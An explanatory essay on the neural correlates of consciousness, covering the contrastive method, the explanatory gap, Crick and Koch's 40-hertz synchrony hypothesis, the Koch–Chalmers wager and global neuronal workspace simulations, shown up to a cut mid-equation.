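# Neural correlates of consciousness and the missing hypotheses that would link them to experience

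## What neural correlates are and what a linking hypothesis would add

Conscious experience is what it is like for someone to see, hear or feel something. Having a headache, for example, feels different from smelling coffee. Philosophers often call such experience phenomenal consciousness, to distinguish it from other senses of "consciousness", such as being awake. For more than three decades neuroscientists have looked for the brain activity that goes with particular experiences, activity they call the neural correlates of consciousness (NCCs). Knowing which neurons are active when a person smells coffee does not explain why that activity comes with that smell, or with any experience at all. A linking hypothesis would be a testable statement of how, and ideally why, a given kind of brain activity goes with a given experience. Critics say that the leading theories of consciousness lack one,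 but defenders of the theories disagree.

### Defining a neural correlate

Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, popularized the term "neural correlate of consciousness" in a 1994 book. Fink (2016) recounts in *A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* that Crick hoped to show that a person sees red "if and only if" certain neurons or molecules in the head behave in a certain way. That behavior would then be both necessary and sufficient for seeing red, so the person would see red whenever it occurred and at no other time.

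The philosopher Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, argued that a neural correlate need not be necessary for an experience. Two separate brain systems might each be enough for pain. Neither would then be necessary, yet researchers would want to call both correlates of pain. Fink adds the case of patients who lose an experience through brain damage and later regain it, presumably because other neurons have taken over.

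Sufficiency alone is too weak a requirement, because the total state of a person's brain is sufficient for every experience the person is having. Fink gives the example of a listener at the opera who hears a chord. The state of the listener's whole brain is sufficient for hearing the note F in the chord, but also for seeing the singer's red dress and feeling the uncomfortable seat, so calling it the correlate of hearing the F would be true but useless. Chalmers therefore requires the correlate to be minimal, meaning that no proper part of it is sufficient by itself. Tononi and Koch (2008) combine the two requirements by defining the NCC as the "minimal neuronal mechanisms jointly sufficient for any one specific conscious percept". The word "jointly" allows for several mechanisms that have to work together.

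Chalmers's own definition of an NCC is a minimal neural system N whose states map onto states of consciousness, so that N's being in a given state is sufficient, *under conditions C*, for the person to be in the matching conscious state. He needs the qualification because almost nobody believes that a piece of visual cortex, cut out and kept active in a jar, would see anything. Conditions C require a normally working brain. They allow unusual stimuli and limited electrical stimulation but exclude lesions, since damage may change which system correlates with consciousness. So a correlate is "sufficient" only in the sense that the experience reliably accompanies it while the rest of the brain works normally. The definition doesn't settle whether the experience depends on the neural state or the neural state depends on the experience.

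Fink points out that the definition also has a practical drawback. An anaesthetist who looks for a known correlate of pain and fails to find it cannot conclude that the patient is free of pain, because some other brain state might also be enough for pain.

### The contrastive method

During ordinary seeing, activity at every stage from the retina onward correlates with what a person sees, so researchers cannot tell which stage matters for conscious perception. The contrastive method addresses this by comparing brain activity when a person consciously perceives a stimulus with activity when the same stimulus goes unperceived.

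Binocular rivalry is a well-known way to separate brain activity that tracks what a person sees from activity that tracks the stimulus. The experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, such as horizontal stripes to the left and vertical stripes to the right. People usually see the two pictures alternate, with occasional patchy mixtures, rather than a steady blend. Because the input to each eye stays the same throughout, brain activity that changes in step with these switches is tracking the percept.

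The neurophysiologist Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues trained monkeys to press different bars for different pictures, then recorded from single neurons while the monkeys experienced binocular rivalry. In primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, many neurons tuned to vertical stripes kept firing while the monkey reported horizontal ones. In inferior temporal cortex, much further along the visual pathway, nearly all the active neurons were tuned to the reported picture, and their firing switched when the monkey's response did. Vanhoyland, Janssen and Theys (2025) report in *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex* that, in such monkey studies, about 20% of neurons in primary visual cortex and up to 60–90% in inferior temporal cortex follow the percept.

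Vanhoyland and colleagues did similar work in people. They recorded from electrode grids in the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to the shapes of objects, in four neurosurgical patients. They showed a face to one eye and a place to the other, and trained a decoder to tell from the firing which picture a patient was seeing. With three of the five grids, it identified the coming percept about 1.5 seconds before the patient pressed a button to report it. They caution that this lead does not prove that the region starts the switch. In a related procedure, a picture flashed to one eye makes the other eye's picture suddenly disappear from view. Here 23 of 36 selective neurons followed what the patient saw, but 35 of the 36 responded more weakly than when the experimenters physically swapped the pictures. So the region mostly tracks experience but keeps some trace of the unseen picture.

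Results like these leave many candidates for the NCCs. Yildirim and Schneider (2023), in *Neural Dynamics during Binocular Rivalry*, scanned three people and found activity that followed the percept as early as the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eyes and the cortex. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, report that researchers still disagree on whether the NCCs include the prefrontal cortex. One reason is that the contrast also picks up activity that only prepares for an experience or follows from it.

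A deeper limit concerns how anyone knows what the subject is experiencing. No instrument measures experience directly. Chalmers (1998), in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, reconstructs the reasoning behind such experiments in three steps:

1. Experience goes with information that is available for report and for the control of behaviour.
2. That availability goes with neural process N.
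3. Therefore experience goes with neural process N.

Only the second step comes from experiments. Researchers assume the first, usually without saying so, when they count a button press or a monkey's bar press as a sign of seeing. This assumption is reasonable, and Chalmers thinks everyone in the field has to make one like it. But experiments that assume a link between availability and experience cannot also explain that link.

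### The explanatory gap and the hard problem

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, gave the missing explanation its usual name, the explanatory gap. He compared "heat is the motion of molecules" with "pain is the firing of C-fibres" (a type of nerve fibre). Once physics shows how moving molecules make mercury expand and gases rise, nothing about heat remains to explain. The firing of C-fibres explains how an injury leads a person to pull away, but not why pain feels the way it does. Similarly, the physical account of seeing a ripe apple seems to fit the experience people have of ripe cucumbers just as well. Levine did not conclude that materialism is false, because pain might be the firing of C-fibres even if people do not understand how it could be. Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, separated the "easy" problems, such as how a brain discriminates stimuli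 or reports its own states, from the "hard" problem of why any of this comes with experience. In his view, a person could accept a full account of how the brain integrates and reports information and still reasonably ask why there is experience. By contrast, someone who accepts that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information but asks why it is a gene has misunderstood the word "gene". *Theories of consciousness* (Seth and Bayne, 2022) describes how scientists differ over the gap. Some expect a good theory to close it, others hope only to make it feel less mysterious, and still others think the intuition behind it misleads people and deserves no place in the science.

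### Five readings of one correlation

Suppose researchers find a region of visual cortex, area A, whose activity rises whenever a person sees a face and stays low when a face is in front of them but they don't see it. This example is invented, and cleaner than any real finding. At least five explanations fit it.

- Area A's activity causes the experience, as striking a match causes it to light.
- Area A's activity is part of what the experience consists of, as a wall is part of a house. The wall does not produce the house as a separate, later effect.
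- Area A's activity and the experience are identical, as water is H2O.
- Area A's activity is a consequence of the experience, or of whatever underlies it. Perhaps A helps the person remember the face just seen.
- Area A's activity and the experience share a cause, as a falling barometer and a storm both come from a drop in air pressure.

The philosopher Kriegel gives a similar list in *Beyond the Neural Correlates of Consciousness*. As an example of a correlation whose cause is easy to get backwards, he says that Tucson, Arizona, has the largest concentration of asthmatics in the United States despite its dry air. This is because people with asthma move there, not because the air causes asthma. His list has six entries, one more than the list above, because he treats being part of an experience and being identical with it as one entry and adds two more exotic possibilities: that experience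 makes up the brain activity, or that some third thing makes up both. He also connects the entries to old positions on mind and body. A form of dualism is true if brain activity causes experience as something distinct from itself, and materialism is true if brain activity constitutes experience.

Researchers may be able to rule out some of these readings by intervening. If they stimulate area A and the person starts to see faces, A is unlikely to be just an after-effect, although the stimulation may have spread to other areas and the test has other complications. But A could still be a cause of the experience, part of it, or identical to it, because in each case changing A should change the experience. Kriegel argues that experiments may never be able to distinguish causation from constitution, and he considers two places where a difference should appear.

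Timing cannot establish whether a neural state causes an experience or constitutes it. A cause comes slightly before its effect, whereas H2O does not come before the water it constitutes. Suppose one neural state occurs at the instant a face experience begins, another occurs just before it, and both accompany the experience every time. The materialist takes the simultaneous state as the correlate and the dualist takes the earlier one, and the recordings fit both views equally well. A more precise clock would not help, because timing an experience depends on introspection, which itself takes time. To subtract that delay, an experimenter would have to know whether the neural state behind introspection causes the introspective experience or constitutes it, which is the question the experiment was meant to answer.

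Mechanism is the other place where causation and identity might differ. A chemist can find the chemical steps between striking a match and the flame, but there are no steps between H2O and water, because they are the same thing. Intermediate steps between area A and the experience would therefore favour causation. But dualists such as Chalmers hold that experience is a basic feature of the world, like the basic properties of particles, and basic causal steps have no mechanism beneath them, so both sides predict that researchers will find no intermediate steps.

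Materialists often reply that their view is simpler because it posits one kind of thing, while dualism posits two. Kriegel grants that a hypothesis can be more probable because it posits fewer *events*. For example, the tailbone is more likely to have originated once, in a common ancestor of humans and monkeys, than twice separately. But dualism and materialism differ over how many *kinds* of thing exist, and he sees no reason to think a world with fewer kinds is more likely.

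He calls the considerations behind the argument powerful but says he is not entirely persuaded, and he allows that the lack of an experiment may be a failure of imagination. The point about mechanism also protects only a dualist who makes experience fundamental, since anyone who proposed intermediate causal steps would have a testable theory. A defender of identity can also say that chemists faced the same choice between "H2O is water" and "H2O produces water at the same instant by a brute law", and accepted the identity without an experiment to separate the two. Levine would answer that chemistry left nothing about water unexplained, while the firing of C-fibres does not explain how pain feels. On this view, much of the case for identity depends on whether the identity explains anything.

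### What a linking hypothesis has to do

A researcher who offers a linking hypothesis, whether it concerns area A, oscillations or the spread of information across the cortex, has three jobs.

The researcher has to name the brain variable. "Activity in area A" could mean how fast its neurons fire, whether they fire in time with each other, which of them fire, or how far their signals travel. These can vary independently, so nobody can test a claim about such activity without knowing which one the researcher means.

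The researcher also has to say which experience would change if that variable changed, and how. If an experimenter increases the firing in area A while someone is looking at a house, researchers cannot tell from a list of past correlations whether that person will see a face, a distorted house, or the same house as before. Chalmers explains in his 2000 paper that if the content the neurons represent matches the content of the experience, researchers can extend the match to untested cases. If they have only found that one arbitrary brain state goes with horizontal stripes and another with vertical stripes, they have no basis for predicting which state goes with diagonal ones.

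Finally, the researcher has to say why the variable goes with that experience and not with another, or with none. Seth and Bayne use rivalry to distinguish two questions. When a person in rivalry sees the house and not the face, the first question is why the brain's response to the house is conscious while its response to the face is not. The second is why seeing a house feels the way it does, and not like seeing a face or hearing a bell. Many theorists address only one of these questions.

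This last demand is the contested one. An experimenter could meet the other two and stay neutral between cause, part and identity. A theorist might also reject it and propose that the link between brain activity and experience is a basic law with no further explanation, though such a law would not explain why it holds. Levine considers the comparison with the gravitational constant, which physicists accept as a plain fact about the universe. He finds it odd that such a fact should appear only in highly organised systems such as brains, when everything else about those systems seems to follow from the physics of their parts.

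## Crick and Koch's 40-hertz hypothesis

In the 1980s most neuroscientists and cognitive scientists wrote about the brain without mentioning consciousness. In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990), Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch attributed this partly to the legacy of behaviourism, a school of psychology that studied only observable behaviour, and partly to the fact that most researchers could see no useful way to approach the problem. To approach it, they assumed that some active processes in the brain go with consciousness while others do not, and asked what the difference is. They proposed that it might be neurons in separate parts of the visual cortex firing in step about 40 times a second.

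### The questions they set aside

Crick and Koch began by listing topics they would not argue about. They gave no formal definition of consciousness because they thought an early one would mislead. They considered it too early to debate what consciousness is for, and they left out self-consciousness and the will.

They also left out qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red. Some philosophers hold that no objective science could establish whether two people see the same red. Crick and Koch called this a difficult issue that was "for the moment, best left on one side". They thought that if the exact neural correlate of seeing red were known, it might become plausible that two people see red alike. But they also wrote that any adequate theory "should explain how we see color at all".

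They kept to this policy for more than a decade. According to Lepauvre and Melloni (2021), in *The search for the neural correlate of consciousness*, Crick and Koch's 1998 paper *Consciousness and Neuroscience* put philosophical questions aside in favour of the "easy" problem of finding which neural activity correlates with experience. In *A framework for consciousness*, Crick and Koch (2003) still thought a head-on attack on qualia would be fruitless, but hoped that a causal explanation of the neural correlate would make the problem clearer. Their programme came no closer to a linking hypothesis than this expectation that the link would become clear once the correlate was known.

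The 1990 paper also rested on a guess that pain, vision and every other form of consciousness share one basic mechanism, or a few. If so, researchers could study whichever form was easiest. Crick and Koch chose vision because the visual system is fairly similar in humans and monkeys and because experimenters knew a good deal about it.

### How synchrony would bind an object

When someone listens to a friend talking, neurons in one visual area respond to the movement of the friend's face, others in a different visual area to its colour, and others in auditory cortex to the words. No single area has neurons that correspond to everything the person sees. The brain also could not have a separate neuron for every possible object, because there are too many combinations of shape, colour, motion and position. Yet the person sees one friend, and neuroscientists call the question of how the brain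 joins these scattered responses the binding problem.

Evolution and practice solve part of the problem. A reader who has seen the letter A thousands of times probably has strongly connected neurons for it. But people also recognise at a glance objects with new combinations of features, and the neurons involved are unlikely to be strongly connected already. Crick and Koch wanted a mechanism that could join any set of neurons quickly and then release them. They proposed roughly the following sequence.

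1. Attention selects a place in the visual field. The brain may keep a map of how far each location stands out from its neighbours in colour, motion or depth, and the strongest location wins. Attention may then move on every 60 milliseconds or so, faster than the eyes can.
2. Feedback signals, perhaps from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex, reach the visual areas that hold the features of the object at that place. They set the relevant neurons oscillating together, probably at 40 to 70 hertz.
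3. The neurons now act as a group. At 40 hertz one cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, and neurons responding to the colour of the face fire at the same point in the cycle as neurons responding to its movement. Spikes that reach a receiving neuron together affect it more than the same number of scattered spikes.
4. The bound object enters working memory, which holds a few items for some seconds. Crick and Koch liked the idea that the oscillations themselves switch on this memory, but conceded that it had "no experimental support".

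In this scheme, the oscillations convey only which neurons belong together. If only a few distinct oscillations can coexist, the scheme would also explain why people can attend to only a few things at once.

The hypothesis left unexplained why people feel that they see more than the object they are attending to. Crick and Koch suggested a second form of awareness, which they called "fleeting awareness". It would last a fraction of a second, take in a great deal, and not require binding by 40-hertz synchrony. They weren't sure that it exists. If it does, then on their account synchrony is the correlate of only one kind of visual awareness.

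The hypothesis is unusually specific as a statement about the brain. It identifies the relevant variable as the timing of spikes across areas, as distinct from how fast the neurons fire. It predicts that if the neurons for an object lose their synchrony while firing just as much, the object should drop out of working awareness. The paper does not explain why this timing comes with experience. Chalmers raised this objection in his 1995 paper on the hard problem, where he used Crick and Koch as a test case. He argued that only binding and memory connect the oscillations to experience, and that Crick and Koch never address why binding and memory should come with experience.

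This is a fair description of the paper, but it is less damaging than it sounds. Crick and Koch had said they would leave qualia for later. The unity of a seen object is also a feature of experience, so a mechanism that produced it would explain something about what seeing is like, even if it did not explain why seeing involves any experience at all.

### The evidence from cats and from people

Neuroscientists call oscillations between roughly 30 and 100 hertz the gamma band. The findings that impressed Crick and Koch came mostly from cats. In one experiment, two neurons about 7 millimetres apart in a cat's primary visual cortex oscillated together at about 50 hertz when the cat was shown one long moving bar of light. When two shorter, separate bars moved instead, the same neurons were much less synchronized. So the synchrony depended on whether the neurons were responding to one object or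 to two.

Most of these cats were under light anaesthesia. Crick and Koch noted that nobody knew how aware the animals were, but pointed out that similar oscillations occur in alert cats, so the anaesthetic was probably not producing them. Even so, if some of the anaesthetised cats were aware of nothing, synchrony is not sufficient for experience.

Later work on binocular rivalry gave the hypothesis better support. *Human visual cortical gamma reflects natural image structure* reports that in the cat experiments, the picture that wins the rivalry induces stronger gamma activity and the suppressed picture induces weaker gamma activity, while firing rates hardly change. This suggested that the timing of neurons' firing might follow perception even when their firing rate does not, as the 1990 paper required. *Oscillatory Correlates of Visual Consciousness* (2017) credits this "40 Hz hypothesis"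 with helping to revive the scientific study of consciousness.

In their 2003 paper, Crick and Koch no longer regarded synchronised firing as sufficient for consciousness. They gave it the smaller role of helping one coalition of neurons compete against others.

Recordings from inside the human brain at first seemed to support a link between gamma activity and consciousness. Stockart and colleagues describe a study in which patients with electrodes on the visual cortex tried to recognise pictures that were shown briefly and then masked by a second image. Some sites responded to only one category of picture, often faces. At these sites, activity between 30 and 70 hertz was stronger when the patient recognised the picture, starting about 150 milliseconds after it appeared.

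In *Local category-specific gamma band responses in the visual cortex…* (2012), Aru, Axmacher and colleagues tested whether gamma responses of this kind follow what a person consciously perceives. Experimenters usually make a picture easier to see by adding visual information, so a gamma response that grows with seeing might only be growing with the amount of information. Aru and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the higher visual cortex of patients with epilepsy and made degraded images easier to perceive, either by adding sensory evidence or by letting the patients see the image beforehand. Both methods changed how often the patients reported perceiving the image, but the gamma response changed only with the sensory evidence. If gamma were the correlate of perceiving, it should have changed in both cases.

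Perry (2016), in *The visual gamma response to faces reflects the presence of sensory evidence*, reached the same conclusion with healthy volunteers and a different design. He measured the brain's magnetic fields while 25 people each viewed 400 pictures of faces, scrambled to varying degrees. The face was too scrambled to detect in 100 trials and easy to see in another 100. In the other 200 it was at the threshold, so people sometimes saw a face in the same kind of picture and sometimes didn't. At the threshold, Perry found no significant difference in gamma between trials in which people saw a face and trials in which they didn't. Gamma did, however, rise with the amount of face information in the picture.

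Perry's null result came from a modest sample, so the study could have missed a small effect. The result is more convincing alongside the patient study, which used electrodes inside the skull and found the same dissociation. However, both studies measured the strength of gamma in local patches of cortex. Crick and Koch's hypothesis was about neurons in different areas firing in step, which the strength of gamma within one area does not measure. The two studies are therefore strong evidence against local gamma as a correlate of seeing but weaker evidence against the original hypothesis, which the cat experiments test more directly.

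### Prerequisites, correlates and consequences

Even if gamma follows the evidence and not the experience, it may still help produce the experience. Two 2012 papers introduced terms for this possibility. *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness*, by Aru, Bachmann and colleagues, and *The 'correlates' in neural correlates of consciousness*, by de Graaf, Hsieh and Sack, distinguish three groups of brain processes that accompany a conscious perception.

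- Prerequisites come before the experience and help a stimulus to become conscious. Attention and prior expectation are the usual examples.
- The correlate proper is the activity that goes directly with the experience.
- Consequences follow from the experience. They include storing what one saw in memory, thinking about it, and pressing a button to report it.

The contrastive method cannot separate these. Suppose an experimenter flashes the same faint face 200 times, and the viewer reports seeing it 100 times. The experimenter averages the brain activity for the seen and unseen trials separately, then subtracts one average from the other. The picture is always the same, so it cannot explain the difference. But on many of the seen trials, the viewer was paying closer attention just before the flash, and on all of them the viewer also remembered a face and had a face to report. The difference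 therefore combines the effects of attention, experience, memory and report, and running more trials would measure their total more precisely without separating them.

This may explain why competent laboratories using the same logic got incompatible answers. Lepauvre and Melloni cite one study of barely visible stimuli that found the best correlate in the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, about 100 milliseconds after the stimulus. Studies of masked words instead found it in a widespread network of frontal and parietal areas. The contrast alone cannot show whether the early signal is a prerequisite for experience and the frontal activity a consequence of it, or whether one of them is the correlate.

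To separate the prerequisites, correlates and consequences of seeing, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the others still, as Aru and colleagues did when they used prior exposure to change what patients saw. In *Gamma band activity and the P3 reflect postperceptual processes, not visual awareness*, Pitts and colleagues (2014) varied whether people were aware of a shape and, independently, whether the shape mattered for their task. Gamma measured at the scalp was absent when people saw a shape that didn't matter for their task. Gamma therefore looked like a consequence of seeing, whereas in Aru and colleagues' intracranial study it looked like a prerequisite. The two studies may not have measured the same process, since one recorded from the scalp and the other from inside the skull, but neither found the pattern expected of a correlate of seeing.

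Researchers have since run experiments in which subjects report nothing, to remove more of the consequences of experience. Lepauvre and Melloni call the whole procedure distillation, and it can rule out some of the interpretations of a correlation raised by the case of area A. If activity disappears when subjects don't have to remember or report anything, it was an after-effect. But even if researchers removed every confound, the remaining activity could still be a cause of the experience, a part of it, or identical to it. Distillation also faces the timing problem Kriegel described, because researchers can't call an early signal a mere prerequisite without some idea of when the experience begins. Lepauvre and Melloni expect an explanation eventually, but they judge that the felt qualities of experience remain as unexplained as they were thirty years ago. They want researchers to rely less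 on the contrast between seen and unseen, and more on methods that try to explain what the experience is like.

### The wager between Koch and Chalmers

Koch had been confident that the search would succeed soon, and in 1998 he bet Chalmers a case of wine that it would do so within 25 years. Accounts of the terms differ. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) describes the question as whether science would have located the seat of consciousness in the brain. According to Scientific American, Koch bet that neuroscientists could determine how consciousness arises there. Finding a neural correlate would settle the bet as Nautilus describes it, but Scientific American's version would require something closer to an explanation.

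Koch lost the bet on either version. He conceded in June 2023 at a conference in New York, where he handed Chalmers a bottle of Madeira on stage. At the same event, researchers first announced the results of a large experiment that tested two leading theories against each other. The results fitted some of each theory's predictions and contradicted others, so nobody could claim that the field had agreed on a correlate. By then there were too many candidates, and the contrastive method had given researchers no accepted way to choose among them.

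Chalmers's victory is weak evidence for his wider view about the hard problem. If researchers had agreed by 2023 that a certain kind of cell in a certain region was the minimal correlate of seeing, Koch would have had a good claim to the wine, but the hard problem would have remained. The failure to find an agreed correlate in 25 years could also reflect poor instruments and confounded experiments rather than an unusually deep problem.

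### Fallon and Pitts on the stream of experience

Michael Pitts, who ran the study of task-relevant shapes, and the philosopher Francis Fallon have since proposed a different reason for the lack of progress in *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, September 2026). They list the usual explanations, which are shifting definitions, imprecise measurements, and the mismatch between third-person science and first-person experience. But they suspect the problem is the common belief that waking life consists of a continuous stream of conscious representations, which includes some thoughts and perceptions and excludes others. Life happens in real time, they write, but "experience may be composed in ragtime", a style of music with offbeat notes and uneven rhythms.

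Such a belief could do damage. The contrastive method needs every trial to count as either seen or unseen. Suppose there is sometimes no fact, 100 or 300 milliseconds after a flash, about whether the flash is part of the person's experience yet. Then an early signal at the back of the brain and a late one at the front would not be rival answers to a single question, and better scanners would not help us choose between them. For the same reason, there would be no sharp borders between prerequisites, correlates and consequences.

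Doubts that consciousness is a continuous stream predate the essay. William James introduced the metaphor into Western psychology in 1890, but The Brains Blog's *Is Consciousness a “Stream”?* finds the same river image in the Abhidharma, a Buddhist philosophical tradition more than a thousand years older, which analysed the flow into discrete moments. The New York Times' *It’s Not a ‘Stream’ of Consciousness* had already reported experiments suggesting that people perceive the world in rhythmic pulses. Crick and Koch's mechanism also worked in discrete steps, with attention moving to a new object about every 60 milliseconds and binding a new set of neurons each time. The 40-hertz hypothesis did not require a continuous stream, so its problems cannot all come from assuming one. Gamma failed to follow perception in experiments that tested perception of one picture at a time.

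Those experiments did assume that each picture was either perceived or not, and Fallon and Pitts have a stronger case on this point. If some of the viewers in Perry's threshold trials had no settled experience until he asked them, then his "seen" and "unseen" groups were partly products of the question. Revising the assumption would not strengthen the case for gamma. It would make the evidence against gamma, and the evidence for every other candidate, harder to interpret until someone found a way to identify the trials that had a definite answer. Researchers elsewhere still use the distinction. A preprint listed among recent articles on The Transmitter's *Consciousness* page reports cortical activity that toggles between a seen image and an unseen one, so that awareness of an image does not always coincide with the activity that tracks it. Describing this mismatch requires knowing which image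 the subject was aware of.

The proposal changes little about the explanatory gap. James was describing how experience feels, and it may feel continuous even if the underlying events are not, in which case a theory would also have to explain the feeling of continuity. If experience does come in uneven fragments, matching each fragment to its own brain event would still produce only a list of correlations. Levine's question about the ripe apple applies to a single glimpse as much as to an unbroken view.

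## The global neuronal workspace and its computer simulations

Whereas Crick and Koch looked for a special kind of firing, the psychologist Bernard Baars started in the late 1980s from what people can do with information once it is conscious. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene (2026), in *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux*, asks what makes a driver aware of a low-fuel light when the car is not. The car's sensor only switches on the light, but a driver who notices it can mention it, remember it, and change route to find a petrol station. Baars proposed that information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace" of limited capacity, which sends its contents to all the mind's specialised systems.

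Dehaene, the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux and their colleagues turned this idea into a theory about neurons, the global neuronal workspace theory. Since 1998 they have built computer simulations of it. Building a simulation requires spelling out every step, which makes it easier to see where experience is supposed to come in.

### From processors to broadcast

The brain has many circuits that each do one job, such as recognising faces or planning a hand movement. Workspace theorists call these circuits processors. Processors run at the same time, mostly on short-range connections, and can do sophisticated work unconsciously. Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, cite an experiment in which words that people could not consciously see set off processing that took in their meaning and reached the motor cortex.

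Other neurons, called workspace neurons, have axons long enough to link distant parts of the cortex in both directions. The 1998 paper places them in many cortical areas, with especially many in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (the upper outer part of the frontal lobes) and the inferior parietal cortex further back. Dehaene cites studies of the macaque cortex that found direct connections between about 66% of all pairs of areas, but between 92% of pairs within a core of frontal, parietal and temporal areas.

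Processors compete to get their signals into the workspace. Workspace neurons send signals back down that amplify some processors and suppress others, and neurons that represent competing objects inhibit one another. As a result, only one pattern can occupy the workspace at a time, although many can coexist in the processors.

A signal that wins this competition starts to sustain itself. Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, called this step ignition. In their simulation, every stimulus, however brief, caused a pulse of activity in the two areas nearest the input. If the stimulus lasted longer than a threshold duration, activity also spread to two higher areas, which sent excitation back down, and the loop kept itself going. Ignition involves only a limited set of neurons, spread over many areas, that all code for the same object.

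Because these neurons connect to every kind of processor, the information they carry becomes available for memory, evaluation, planning and speech. This broadcast also makes the information reportable.

A stimulus can therefore have one of three outcomes. If it is weak, it stays subliminal. If it is strong but attention is elsewhere, it becomes "preconscious", causing intense activity in the sensory processors but not igniting the workspace. If it is strong and the person attends to it, it ignites the workspace and becomes conscious.

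Dehaene holds that the global availability of information "is what we subjectively experience as a conscious state". This is the closest of the five readings of a correlation to identity, because on this view the experience is not a further effect of the broadcast.

### The Stroop simulation

The 1998 simulation is about mental effort. In the Stroop test, a person sees a colour word printed in ink of another colour, such as "blue" in green ink, and has to name the colour of the ink. Reading is so practised that people struggle not to say "blue".

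The simulated network has four units for the words, four for the ink colours and four for the spoken names. The connections from words to names are stronger than those from colours to names, because people read words more often than they name colours. Workspace units, with random connections to and from these processors, can influence all of them. The activity of each excitatory unit follows a rule of this form:

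activity = sigmoid(ascending input × F(descending input))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. F equals 1 when the unit receives no signal from the workspace, approaches 2 when that signal is strongly positive, and approaches 0 when it is strongly negative. The workspace thus strengthens or weakens signals that the processors already carry.

The network named plain colours, and read colour words printed in conflicting ink, without workspace activity. After trial 20 the task changed without warning, and the network was rewarded only for naming the ink colour. It made a run of errors, each of which raised a "vigilance" signal, and workspace units began to switch on in varying combinations. After a search of about 30 trials, the network settled on a combination that amplified the colour units and suppressed the word units. With practice the direct connections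 from colours to names grew stronger and the workspace became inactive, though it reactivated sharply after any error.

Dehaene and his co-authors compared this time course with brain scans. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, are active during effortful tasks, less active as a task becomes automatic, and active again when something new happens. The match is good, and it supports an account of when a task needs central control. About experience, they write only that intense workspace activity "might be associated with a subjective feeling of conscious effort", and no quantity in the model represents that feeling.

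### The attentional blink

In 2003 Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux applied the theory to perception in *A neuronal network model linking subjective reports and objective physiological data during conscious perception*. Their model links reports to brain activity. They simulated individual spiking neurons, arranged in columns that included the thalamus, across four areas from low to high. Signals travelled up through fast synapses and back down through slow ones.

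Simulations of the global neuronal workspace reproduce the attentional blink. When people look for two targets in a rapid stream of items, they often miss the second if it appears within about half a second of the first (Hommel, Kessler and colleagues, 2006, *How the brain blinks*). In the simulation, the first target ignites the higher areas and occupies them for a while. The second target still excites the lower areas, but the activity already in the higher areas inhibits its signal, which dies out. The same target would have ignited the workspace if it had come later.

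A rival account could also predict that people miss some second targets, but the distinctive prediction is that they should either see a target fully or miss it, with few cases in between, because the higher areas either ignite or do not. The 2003 paper reports this pattern in human volunteers. Dehaene lists two further predictions and cites experiments that bear on each. The blink should last longer when the first target is harder to process, and it should occur only if the person consciously perceived the first target.

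The evidence from masking is less clear. When a second image quickly follows a picture, people do not report the picture until the gap between the two exceeds a threshold, as Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) explain in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*. As experimenters lengthen the gap in small steps, people's visibility ratings rise along a steep but continuous curve. Averaging over many all-or-none trials would produce the same curve, so it does not refute ignition. The best evidence for all-or-none seeing therefore comes from the blink, and the pattern may not hold for every way of making a stimulus hard to see.

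### All-or-none access in one equation

One simulated unit is enough to show why a loop of excitation gives an all-or-none result. Let r be the unit's activity, between 0 and 1, and let I be the input from a stimulus. At each step the unit updates itself:

r_next = 1 / (1 + exp(5 − 10r − I))

The term 10r is the excitation that the unit feeds back to itself, and 5 is a resistance that input and feedback have to overcome. With no input, the unit rests near r = 0.007. The table shows how r changes from there, first with an input of 1 and then with an input of 2.

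| Step | r with I = 1 | r with I = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.097 |
| 6 | 0.022 | 0.163 |
| 9 | 0.022 | 0.438 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 0.798 |
| 12 | 0.022 | 0.999 |

With the weaker input, the unit settles near 0.02 and returns to 0.007 when the input ends. With the stronger input, it rises slowly for several steps and then sharply. If the input then stops, r falls only to about 0.993 and stays there, because the unit's feedback alone is more than enough to overcome the resistance.

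Doubling the input changed the outcome almost fiftyfold because, without input, the unit has two stable levels, 0.007 and 0.993, with an unstable level at exactly 0.5 between them. The unit falls to the low level if it is below 0.5 and climbs to the high level if it is above. An input larger than about 1.81 removes the low level, so the unit climbs from rest to the high one. If the input of 2 stops after nine steps, r has reached only 0.438 and drops back to rest. If it stops after ten steps, r has passed 0.5 and continues to the high level. This is a simplified version of the threshold duration that Dehaene and Changeux found in 2005.

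The equation accounts for the threshold, the sudden rise, and activity that outlasts the stimulus, but it leaves out much of the theory. It has no noise, so the same input always gives the same result, whereas people shown the same faint stimulus sometimes see it and sometimes do not. It has no competitors, no other units to broadcast to, and nothing to switch it off. It also leaves out experience. An electronic latch, the circuit that stores a single bit in a computer, also has two stable states and stays in one after its input ends, and few people think a latch sees anything. If ignition goes with experience, that must be because of what ignites and what the activity reaches, since all-or-none jumps are common.

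### Ignition in a model of the monkey cortex

*A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh, Dehaene and colleagues, 2025) puts the same mechanism into a model of the whole macaque cortex. The model has 40 areas, each with two populations of excitatory neurons and one of inhibitory neurons. The strengths of the connections between areas come from studies that traced axons.

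Two kinds of equation do most of the work. One sets the firing rate r of each population:

τ dr/dt = −r + f(total input)

The rate drifts towards f, a function that stays close to zero until the input passes a threshold and then rises. The other equation describes the synapses, where s is the fraction of open channels:

ds/dt = −s/τ + (1 − s)γr
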